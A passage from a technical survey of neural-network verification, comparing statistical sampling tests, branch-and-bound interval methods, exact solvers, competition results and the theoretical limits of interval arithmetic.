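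Narrowing the margin increases the number of draws much faster than raising the confidence does. Halving the margin from 0.01 to 0.005 quadruples the number of draws, from about 38,000 to about 152,000. Keeping the margin at 0.01 and lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in ten billion only triples the number, to about 119,000. On a very small network, sampling is less efficient than branch and bound. In the example, sampling needs about 9,500 draws to get a margin of 0.02, which is enough to prove "at least 0.7" and refute "at least 0.8", whereas branch and bound did both with 69 boxes.

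Hoeffding's bound is also wasteful when failures are rare, because it allows for the worst case, in which p is near 0.5. A simpler argument works if the sample contains no failures at all. If the violation rate is δ or more, n draws all succeed with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Keeping this below α requires

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ)

A tester needs about 69,000 draws without a failure to show at 99.9% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. With the one-sided Hoeffding bound, the tester would need about 345 million.

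This zero-failure rule can reject good networks. A network with a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has an even chance of failing at least once in 69,000 draws. The tester can't repeat the test until a run has no failures, because a bad network would eventually pass too. A test that allows one failure from the outset needs about 92,000 draws.

### Tests that stop early

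A tester who fixes the number of draws in advance has to guess how close the true probability is to the threshold. It is tempting to check the estimate after every draw and stop once the answer looks clear. But each check is another opportunity for a lucky streak, and Hoeffding's bound covers only one check. VeriFair, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, uses a wider margin that is valid whenever the tester stops. At confidence 1 − α, the margin after n draws is

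√[(0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/α)) / n]

At 99.9% confidence, this margin takes about 85,000 draws to shrink to 0.01, more than twice as many as Hoeffding's bound requires. But the tester can stop sooner when a wider margin is enough to answer the question. The margin reaches 0.05 after about 3,300 draws, so if the estimate is then 0.75, the tester has shown that p is at least 0.7.

For demographic parity, VeriFair samples the two groups separately and combines the estimates by rules much like those of interval arithmetic. Suppose the estimated approval rates are 0.30 for the disadvantaged group and 0.40 for the other, each accurate to within 0.01. The ratio is then at most 0.31/0.39, or about 0.795, so the network fails the 0.8 requirement. The error probabilities of the two estimates add up, so each is allowed half of the total. On a network with about 16 million parameters that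 recognises hand-drawn sketches, VeriFair finished in 697 seconds with an error probability of at most one in ten billion. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, VeriFair may never finish, and branch and bound has the same problem.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the violation rate is below a threshold without estimating the rate precisely. It starts with tests that need few samples because they compare widely separated rates. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.3. PROVERO first tests whether the rate is below 0.03 or above 0.06. It rejects the lower hypothesis, but the rate could still be on either side of the threshold. It then tests whether the rate is below 0.15 or above 0.25, gets the answer "above 0.25", and concludes that the rate exceeds the threshold.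 If these early tests are inconclusive, PROVERO narrows the gaps towards the threshold and tries again. It divides the total allowed chance of error among all the tests.

With a margin of 0.001 and 99% confidence, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws in this example. Baluta and colleagues give a figure of more than 55 million for direct estimation, but they calculate it from a loose bound. Hoeffding's bound would give about 10.6 million, which is still about 2,500 times as many as PROVERO needs.

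PROVERO guarantees, with at least the chosen confidence, that it will answer "yes" if the violation rate is at or below the threshold and "no" if the rate is above the threshold plus the margin. For rates in between, either answer is acceptable. A "yes" therefore rules out only rates above the threshold plus the margin. In one experiment, the threshold was 1 in 10,000 and the margin was 1 in 1,000, so a "yes" ruled out only rates above 11 in 10,000. The zero-failure rule can rule out the same rates at 99% confidence with about 4,200 clean draws, while PROVERO used about 80,000 on average. The extra draws make PROVERO less likely to reject a good network. A network that violates the property exactly once in 10,000 inputs would fail the zero-failure test about a third of the time, but PROVERO would reject it at most 1% of the time.

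*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PROVERO's series of tests with a single one and adds the verdict "undecided". The paper applies this test to deep-learning compilers, which translate a trained network into faster code for a particular chip. The compiler may reorder the arithmetic, which changes how results are rounded and occasionally makes the compiled network give a different label from the original. The two versions are the same network in exact arithmetic, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not capture this difference. Sampling does, because the tester runs the code that will be used.

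ProCerDCL accepts if an upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement falls to the threshold, and rejects if a lower limit rises above the threshold plus a margin. If neither happens before a fixed maximum number of draws, it returns "undecided". The probability of a wrong acceptance and the probability of a wrong rejection are each kept at or below a chosen limit. If the true rate lies within the margin, accepting and rejecting both count as wrong. This guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's, yet PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws in a direct comparison. When Li and colleagues relaxed their own test to match PROVERO's guarantee, the ratio fell to between 2.3 and 2.4.

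In 840 checks with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, ProCerDCL accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. Each check covered small random changes to one input, and the median check took 13,312 draws. The default chance of error was 1% per check, so the guarantee allows about eight wrong acceptances among the 840.

The test also caught a documented compiler bug, in which the compiled code used a cruder method of interpolating between pixels. The test rejected the faulty version on all 30 images tried, after about 1,000 draws each, and accepted the repaired version on all 30. For a second bug, ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version on 21 images, accepted it on 3 that the bug did not affect, and was undecided on 6.

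### Failures too rare to sample

Baluta and colleagues report an average of 0.003 seconds per draw for large image networks. At that speed, the 69,000 draws that the zero-failure rule requires for a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 take about three and a half minutes. A rate of one in a billion requires 6.9 billion draws, which take about 240 days. Li and colleagues found that their own checks could take millions of runs even at rates near 1 in 10,000, because the true rates were often close to the threshold.

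Multi-level splitting, which Stefan Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose that failure in the two-ReLU example means an output above 0.99. The failing inputs fill two tiny triangles in the corners, with a total probability of 0.0001. The method might then go like this:

1. Draw 1,000 points and find the output level that a tenth of them exceed, which is about 0.68.
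2. Keep only that tenth. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 points again, and move each copy at random, refusing any move that takes it below the level.
3. Find the level that a tenth of the new points exceed, now about 0.9, and repeat.

After four rounds the level is about 0.99, so the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Four thousand ordinary draws would have only a one-in-three chance of containing at least one failure. If the points in each round were independent, the typical error of the estimate would be about 19%, and ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 draws to match it.

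In practice, the copies resemble the points they came from, so the error is larger and hard to bound. Baluta and colleagues note that the method of Webb and colleagues does not let the user set a confidence level. The method also relies on a score that rises gradually towards failure. If a hidden trigger pattern causes the failure, inputs with most of the pattern may score no higher than ordinary ones, in which case the score cannot guide the search.

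Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for this afterwards. In the example, a tester who suspects the two corners could draw only from squares of side 0.01 around them, which have a total probability of 0.0002. About half of these draws fail, and multiplying that fraction by 0.0002 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. A tester who suspected only one corner would get half the true rate and could not detect the mistake from the sample.

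Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared such methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a particular unlikely word or word fragment is the model's top choice on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Their importance-sampling methods favoured inputs that made this output more likely. Their other methods fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling.

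In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of predicting failures after release from a much smaller test. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability would be for the worst prompts in a set up to a thousand times as large. The forecasts assume that the pattern among the worst tested prompts continues beyond them. They are useful warnings, but unlike the zero-failure rule, they don't bound the violation rate.

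### Samples inside a verifier

Some tools combine sampling with bound propagation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which uses samples to tighten linear relaxation. It draws random inputs from the region and uses the smallest and largest sampled values at each hidden ReLU as the limits that CROWN needs. These ranges never exceed the true ranges but can miss part of them.

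In the two-ReLU example, the true input range for both ReLUs is −1 to 1. A few thousand sampled inputs might give a range of −0.98 to 0.98. The upper line for each ReLU is then (z + 0.98)/2, and the two lines add up to 0.98. The resulting claim that the output is at most 0.98 is false at the corner (1, 0), although it is true on 99.96% of the square.

PT-LiRPA's weaker guarantee allows for such corners. With a chosen confidence, the linear bounds hold on at least a chosen fraction of the region. The zero-failure formula gives the number of draws needed for one end of one ReLU's range, again about 69,000 for 99.9% confidence and a fraction of 99.99%. Marzari and colleagues use this formula for both ends at once, but covering both ends takes about 92,000 draws, as many as a test that tolerates one failure. A network with many ReLUs needs more draws, because all the ranges must be right together.

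The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region, also with a chosen confidence. To get it, Marzari and colleagues widen each range by an amount that depends on the gap between the two most extreme values in the sample. This relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, and on an assumption about how the values thin out towards the end of their range. The assumption can fail. In a small worked example, they applied the correction directly to a network's output and got an upper limit of 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. The final bounds from PT-LiRPA still contained the true range in that example, because linear relaxation added slack.

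In tests on ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified, at a stated confidence of at least 99%, disturbances up to 3.62 times as large as those CROWN could prove harmless. A "robust" result from PT-LiRPA should still not be treated as a proof. The method is most useful where formal tools return "unknown".

ε-ProVe keeps the boxes of branch and bound but samples each one instead of bounding it. If 69,000 draws from a box are all safe, then at 99.9% confidence at least 99.99% of the box is safe. A claim about many boxes has to divide the allowed chance of error among them. Boetius and colleagues describe the overall result as a confidence interval for the violation rate under a uniform D, and report that their own certain bounds compare well with it even on speed.

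The verifier NNV has an option based on conformal prediction. Its developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this option scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In the basic form of conformal prediction, a tester runs the network on 999 inputs and records the largest output. The output for the next input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the thousand, so it exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1 in 1,000. This probability is an average over all possible sets of 999 inputs, and some sets give a maximum that is exceeded more often. To be 99.9% confident that the maximum from one particular set will be exceeded less than once per 1,000 inputs on average, the tester needs a set of about 6,900 inputs.

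### Confidence, attackers and real data

Sampling gives a confidence level rather than a proof, but its defenders can reply that a one-in-ten-billion chance of error is acceptable, and probably smaller than the chance of a bug in a complicated verifier. This reply is strong for a single test but weaker when a developer can choose which results to publish. If a developer tests a thousand networks that all narrowly miss a standard, each at 99.9% confidence, about one may pass by luck. An auditor can address this by retesting the chosen network on fresh samples, which requires no access to its weights.

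The objection about attackers is more serious, because attackers do not sample from D when they choose a disturbance. Baluta and colleagues respond that the share of harmful disturbances around an image still indicates how hard the image is to attack. For each image, they found the largest disturbance size at which fewer than about 1 in 1,000 random disturbances cause an error. This size correlated strongly with the smallest disturbance that each of two standard attacks needed, with average coefficients of 0.86 and 0.84.

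Li and colleagues later found a weaker relationship with a different attack. The coefficient averaged about 0.55 over 24 combinations of network and dataset, and was between −0.07 and 0.20 for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks also succeeded with disturbances several times smaller than those that had passed the random test. Sampling around an image can therefore help rank images or networks, but it does not show that an attacker will fail.

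Randomized smoothing is a better answer, though its guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the network and not to the original. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly, so a label with a large enough majority remains the most common. The tester estimates the majority by sampling and can then guarantee, at the chosen confidence, that no disturbance up to a certain size will change the label.

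Sampling has its clearest advantage when nobody can write down the distribution D. A tester can draw from recorded aircraft encounters or past loan applications without describing how they are distributed. This avoids much of the circularity that worried Wing, because the tester uses the data directly instead of first fitting a model to it.

The records must be independent draws, however, and the developer must not have used them to train or select the network. Consecutive frames from one car journey are nearly identical, so 69,000 frames from ten journeys provide much less information than 69,000 independent draws. Records also reflect past conditions, which may change. Multi-level splitting and importance sampling generate new inputs, and the tester must know how probable those inputs are under D, so a tester who has only records cannot use these methods. To show that a lending network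 violates a requirement for fewer than 1 in 10,000 applicants, that tester needs the files of about 69,000 real people.

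## Which methods scale, and why

All the methods described so far handle the two-ReLU network almost instantly. Their speeds differ on larger networks, and this difference is the first evidence for or against Wing's preference for interval methods over exact solvers.

### What complexity theory settles

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a universal specification is NP-complete. Later authors repaired flaws in the proof, and the result stands. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

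The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the problem known as 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

ReLU(c − a − b)

is then 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up one such term per clause and output the number of failed clauses. A second output guards against fractional inputs such as a = 0.5. For each variable it adds

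ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The universal specification "for all inputs between 0 and 1, at least one of the two outputs is positive" is false exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

Measuring a violation rate is at least as hard. Suppose D gives every assignment of n truth values the same probability, and each solution of the formula counts as a violation. The violation rate times 2ⁿ is then the number of solutions, which shows whether any exist. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has only two variables, a solution can be found quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all. Luca Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that computing the violation rate under a uniform D is complete for #P, the class of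 such counting problems. Boetius and colleagues infer that probabilistic verification in general is #P-hard.

These results apply to every complete method. Branch and bound with intervals has the same kind of worst case as an SMT solver, so the hardness of the problem is no reason to prefer either. Sampling avoids this worst case because it accepts a margin of error and a small chance of a wrong answer. The results describe only the worst case and, as Boetius and colleagues point out, #P-hardness does not determine which problems people can solve in practice.

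### Measured times on probabilistic specifications

Boetius and colleagues compared their branch-and-bound algorithm with FairSquare, which finds its boxes with an SMT solver. They ran both on the same desktop computer, without a GPU, and used FairSquare's own test problems, which combine three networks, two fairness requirements concerning a person's sex, and three input distributions. Each tool had 15 minutes per problem, and branch and bound solved four more problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for branch and bound and 44 seconds for FairSquare. The longest times were 17 and 657 seconds, respectively.

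FairSquare was probably slower because of how it finds its boxes, which is the main difference between the tools. The number of cases cannot explain the slowdown, because the networks in this test have only two or three inputs and a single layer of one or two neurons, which leaves hardly any cases to search.

The comparison with SpaceScanner, which works through a network's linear regions, is less controlled. Boetius and colleagues chose 25 reference inputs for one ACAS Xu network and let two of the five input variables vary by up to 5% of their range. For each reference input, they bounded the probability of each of the five possible pieces of advice. These 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average. The mean reported for SpaceScanner was 33 minutes for the same kind of problem on a faster computer. The reference inputs were different, because neither SpaceScanner's code nor the data used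 to train the ACAS Xu networks is public. The choice of inputs alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the exact ratio is not reliable.

A third comparison concerns violation rates for one ACAS Xu safety property under a uniform D. The rival tool, ProVe_SLR, computes the rate exactly:

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
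|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

ProVe_SLR is itself a branch-and-bound program that uses bound propagation, so the table shows how much extra time an exact answer takes, not a comparison between interval methods and solvers. The extra time is large and often unnecessary. If the requirement for N4,3 were a violation rate of at most 3%, the bounds would prove it after ten seconds, and they would refute a limit of 1% within the hour.

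Branch and bound had mixed results against ε-ProVe, which samples boxes and gives an upper bound at 99.9% confidence. For N4,3 and N5,8, branch and bound had a tighter upper bound after 10 seconds than ε-ProVe had after about a minute, and its bound was certain. For N4,9, ε-ProVe reached an upper bound of 0.73% in 20 seconds, while branch and bound was still at 1.55% after a minute. In a longer list of 36 cases, branch and bound was both tighter and faster in 13.

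Plain sampling is more competitive on these networks. After an hour of computation, the bounds for N4,3 are 0.63 percentage points apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 383,000 samples give an equally narrow range at 99.9% confidence. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so these samples require about five billion multiplications. A desktop computer can do those in seconds, so the only advantage of the hour-long computation is that its bounds are certain.

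### The number of inputs

Most undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and violating inputs, which has d − 1 dimensions when the network has d inputs. Halving the side length of the boxes therefore halves the total probability of the undecided ones but multiplies their number by 2^(d−1). For a network with five inputs, halving the gap between the bounds should take about 16 times as much computation.

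The measured times roughly agree. Between one minute and one hour, the gap for N4,3 and N5,8 shrank at a rate of one halving per 20-fold increase in time. For N4,9, the rate was one halving per fourfold increase. Sampling needs four times as many draws to halve its margin, regardless of the number of inputs. With more than three inputs, extra precision should therefore usually take less computation by sampling than by splitting boxes.

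Boetius and colleagues made a series of eight problems from US census data to find where their algorithm stops working. Each problem is to decide whether a network of ten neurons that predicts income satisfies demographic parity with respect to sex. The first network has one input and the last has eight. All the inputs are discrete, so the number of possible people is finite. There are 2 with one input, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Up to three inputs, running the network on every possible person was faster than branch and bound. Branch and bound was faster from four inputs on and solved the problem with seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but it did not finish the one with eight inputs within an hour.

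The size of the network had much less effect. Boetius and colleagues also tested four-input networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons and networks with up to ten layers, and the running time hardly changed. This is encouraging, because an exact search over 10,000 ReLUs may have to check up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. But the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, so the boundary between their yes and no answers may have been no more complicated than the small one's. The result could be different for a task that needs a large network.

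Better-placed cuts help. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that samples points in an undecided box, favouring those whose outputs lie close to the safety limit, and then fits a regression tree to them. The tree splits the box into smaller boxes by cutting on one input at a time, and the cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN then tries to decide each smaller box.

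Li and colleagues compared this program with ProbStar, which follows a ReLU network's linear regions and is thus closer to an exact solver. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the new program's upper and lower bounds on the probability of safety differed by 0.015 to 0.076, and ProbStar's by 0.046 to 0.120. ProbStar's bounds were wider on every network. Without parallel computing, the new program was 2.3 to 8.2 times as fast as ProbStar on eight of the networks and 23 times as fast on the ninth. The eight probably give a fairer estimate, because the researchers had tuned their settings on the ninth by trying 250 combinations.

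A basic form of branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This shows that performance depends heavily on how the program splits the box, but not how the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues would have performed, since it uses a more sophisticated rule for choosing splits.

The hardest test was a controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs that lands a simulated rocket. For four combinations of network and safety property, Li and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the probability were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 apart, while ProbStar's were between 0.36 and 0.83 apart. Li and colleagues' program took at most 34 seconds because it stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 0.001. A longer run would have narrowed the bounds, but with a gap of 0.65 the probability remains largely unknown. Li and colleagues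 acknowledge that the computation their method requires can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The annual competition

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers uses only universal specifications, so its results show how the methods scale on problems that don't involve probability. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation on a GPU with branch and bound, has won every year since 2021. In 2025 it solved 2,575 problems in the main track, according to Kaulen and colleagues. NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from SAT solvers, came second with 2,437, and PyRAT came third with 2,092.

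The main track of 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. Ladner and colleagues report these results for six of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
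| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

Vibecheck was a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound on a GPU.

NeuralSAT's fall from second to fourth place is weak evidence about the speed of its method. Penalties for wrong answers reduced its score to zero in two of the 24 groups. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

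SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen deliberately kept simple, is a useful baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, and stops if neither succeeds. It never splits a problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several groups had removed problems that CROWN alone could prove. The ACAS Xu group largely avoids both difficulties, since its networks are small and its problems are the original ones. In that group, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139, so even for networks with 300 ReLUs, tight bounds without splitting leave many provable properties unproved.

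Edoardo Manino designed one group of problems by encoding 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as described above. Fifty of the formulas have a solution and 50 do not, and each has between 2 and 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems. PyRAT and NNV found a solution to every solvable formula, but PyRAT proved unsolvability for only 39 of the other 50, and NNV for none.

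Methods built on continuous bounds can therefore solve purely logical problems if they also split cases. Manino designed the test to check whether verifiers answer correctly, so it does not show that these methods could replace SAT solvers. A modern SAT solver solves a random formula with 100 variables in a fraction of a second.

The competition no longer directly tests a conventional SMT solver. Marabou was among the leaders in 2023 and 2024, according to Boetius and colleagues, but did not take part in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is nnenum, which can follow a network's linear regions exactly and won the first competition in 2020. In 2026 it still proved all 139 of the true ACAS Xu properties but had few results on larger networks. Its eleventh place understates what the method can do, because it ran without a GPU and attempted only about half of the groups.

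### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 specifications cover small changes to particular photographs. The changes can affect anything from a single pixel to the whole image, but many of the specifications leave most of the image fixed. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16.

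A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Six image classifiers in the same competition have far fewer parameters than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60 problems about them. Kaulen, who proposed this group of problems, had first run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about the same classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It did not finish 5% of them, and Kaulen made sure the group included some of those unfinished problems.

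Memory also limits scale, because in the usual implementation a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds must all fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of a network with 4,096 input dimensions and one layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but bounding the output for a batch of 2,048 inputs used about 27 gigabytes at peak. Dividing the work between two GPUs nearly halved the peak on each.

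That approach can loosen the bounds on deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried splitting only the stored weights across GPUs, which left every bound unchanged and lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory was used by the adjustable slopes that the optimised version of CROWN keeps for each neuron. Splitting only the weights across more GPUs will therefore not make it possible to verify much larger models.

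For a language model, a program can also compute guaranteed bounds on a probability from the probabilities that the network assigns to each possible next token, without bounding the network itself. Suppose the answer to a particular prompt must not contain a certain phone number. The program can build a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Each finished answer without the number adds its probability to the lower bound on the probability of a safe answer, and each partial answer that already contains the number subtracts its probability from the upper bound.

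If the model has probability 0.7 of outputting "No." and then stopping, for instance, the lower bound is 0.7 after a few steps. The bookkeeping is the same as for good and bad boxes, and the size of the network affects only how much computation each run takes. The method suits short answers, because the probability of long answers is spread over so many texts that the undecided share may never become small. Each tree also covers only one prompt, so a statement about all prompts in a large set needs a separate argument.

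### Where the speed comes from

Each calculation is easier in an interval method than in an exact solver, because an exact solver has to resolve every subproblem it takes up. FairSquare's solver, for example, has to find a box in which every point satisfies the property, and nonlinear or high-dimensional regions make this difficult. Branch and bound only has to bound the output on a box it already has. It can make many inconclusive attempts because each one takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network.

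These attempts are also easy to run in parallel, because bound propagation performs the same matrix multiplications for every subproblem. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass on a GPU. The simplex method, which Reluplex and MILP solvers use, is harder to parallelize because each step depends on the last and different subproblems need different sequences of steps. α,β-CROWN builds the choice of ReLU cases into the bounds themselves, so it does not have to solve a linear program at the end of each branch.

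Hardware only partly explains which methods scale, however. Li and colleagues measured an average 4.8-fold speed-up from parallel computing on ACAS Xu, much smaller than some of the differences between methods. The method of Boetius and colleagues outperformed FairSquare without a GPU.

Bound propagation is also fast because one set of bounds can prove many linear regions safe at once. If 40 ReLUs are undecided on a box, their cases can combine in up to 2⁴⁰ ways. A method that follows linear regions has to visit each combination that occurs, even if the output is far from the safety limit in all of them. In that case, bound propagation can prove the whole box safe in one pass.

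For probabilistic specifications, partial results are also valuable, as the bounds on N4,3 after ten seconds show. This advantage comes more from the type of specification than from the use of intervals, because FairSquare and SpaceScanner also produce bounds that tighten as they run.

The last source of speed is that a box's probability is easy to compute, but relying on boxes seriously limits how many inputs a method can handle. The best verifiers for universal specifications can handle images with thousands of pixels because they split on the cases of a ReLU instead of on the inputs. Boetius and colleagues explain that splitting on a ReLU creates regions that are not boxes, and that integrating a distribution over such regions takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm splits only on inputs. This largely explains why guaranteed bounds on probabilities have reached only eight or nine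 inputs, while proofs of universal specifications have reached 150,528.

### Testing Wing's reason

Wing preferred interval methods because the model, the property and the environment are statistical, but this does not seem to be the main reason for their speed. Bound propagation on GPUs also wins in the competition, where the networks are fixed, the specifications are universal and there is no input distribution. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools there seem to be converging on this method, combined with branch and bound.

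The comparison with FairSquare also separates the two explanations, because both tools verify probabilistic specifications and benefit in the same ways. Both can leave improbable boxes undecided, report partial results and easily compute the probability of a box. FairSquare was still 11 times slower at the median. The tools differ in how long they take to decide what a network does on a box, and that problem would be the same if the inputs were not random. The test is small, and a more modern solver than FairSquare, which dates from 2017, might narrow the gap.

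The results also don't support the sharp contrast in Wing's slide between continuous methods and exact solvers. The winners search through cases, as solvers do. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck use MILP solvers for some problems, and NeuralSAT has stayed among the leaders with a search procedure taken directly from SAT solving. SuperSimple, the only tool in the 2026 table that relies on bounds without splitting the problem into cases, proved about a quarter as many properties as the winner.

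Wing's reference to continuous domains is better supported than the appeal to statistics. Bound propagation works well on ordinary networks because small changes in input cause limited changes in output, so a small box of inputs has a narrow output range. This reasoning does not apply to networks built on step functions, such as binarized ones. The 2026 competition included 45 specifications for largely binarized traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the other nine. The specialised SAT solver of Yang and colleagues was far more successful at proofs on other binarized networks, so exact search may still be the better choice for such models.

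## What interval bounds give up in precision and reliability

Interval methods compute bounds quickly, but the bounds can be too loose to decide the specification, and a proof based on them may not hold for the network that actually runs. Researchers have found ways around most of these problems, but the fixes often make the network less accurate.

### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it tracks the range of each quantity but not whether two quantities depend on the same input. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of x as if they could take different values.

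The two-ReLU network has the same problem. On the box in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 add up to 0, so the possible pairs of differences lie on a line. Interval arithmetic replaces this line with a square and takes the network's maximum at the corner where both differences equal 0.5, which no input can reach.

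Splitting reduces the error but does not remove it. On a box of side h on the diagonal, the interval bound is 2h, twice the true maximum, however small h is. Away from the diagonal, each difference has a fixed sign, so the interval bounds are exact.

The looseness comes from the way a network computes a function, not from the function itself. These two formulas agree for every x:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

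ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Both formulas equal 1 when x is negative, fall to 0 at x = 1, and stay at 0 after that. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2 for the upper formula but the exact range of 0 to 1 for the lower one, which uses x only once. Baader and colleagues show the same effect with two networks that compute this function.

### What a different network can achieve

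Interval bounds depend heavily on how a function is written, but Baader and colleagues proved that any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network with precise bounds. For any error δ above 0, some such network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. So for any accurate and robust network, there is another that computes nearly the same function and whose robustness can be proved with intervals.

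The near-copy may be far larger than the original network. The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from many small bumps on a grid. It clips each slice's output so that interval analysis loses no more precision on that slice than the slice's height. For the function that the example network computes with two ReLUs, at δ = 0.1, this construction needs 20 slices and a 40-by-40 grid, and the lowest slice alone takes more than 140,000 bumps.

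*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other common activation functions, including the sigmoid. It also shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no program can efficiently turn any given network into one with tight interval bounds. If a program could, a single interval calculation on the new network would give the range of the original network's output. For outputs between 0 and 1, the paper proves that finding this range to within any error below 0.5 is harder than an NP-complete problem. A program can achieve an error of 0.5 by always answering 0.5 for both ends of the range.

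*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a different limit. In its example, a network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and intervals must prove the correct sign around each point for every radius below 1, which is half the distance to the next point. No ReLU network of any size or shape can meet both requirements, even though a small one classifies every input in these ranges correctly.

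The proof depends on the network outputting 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that interval arithmetic then includes 0 in the output range it computes for some box strictly between −1 and 1, where the true output is always positive.

The impossibility result is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues, which allows an error of δ. If we require proofs only up to a radius of 0.99, a suitable network exists, because the target function can change sign in the narrow gaps that remain. The impossibility result therefore matters little in practice by itself, since few specifications need to hold right up to the decision boundary.

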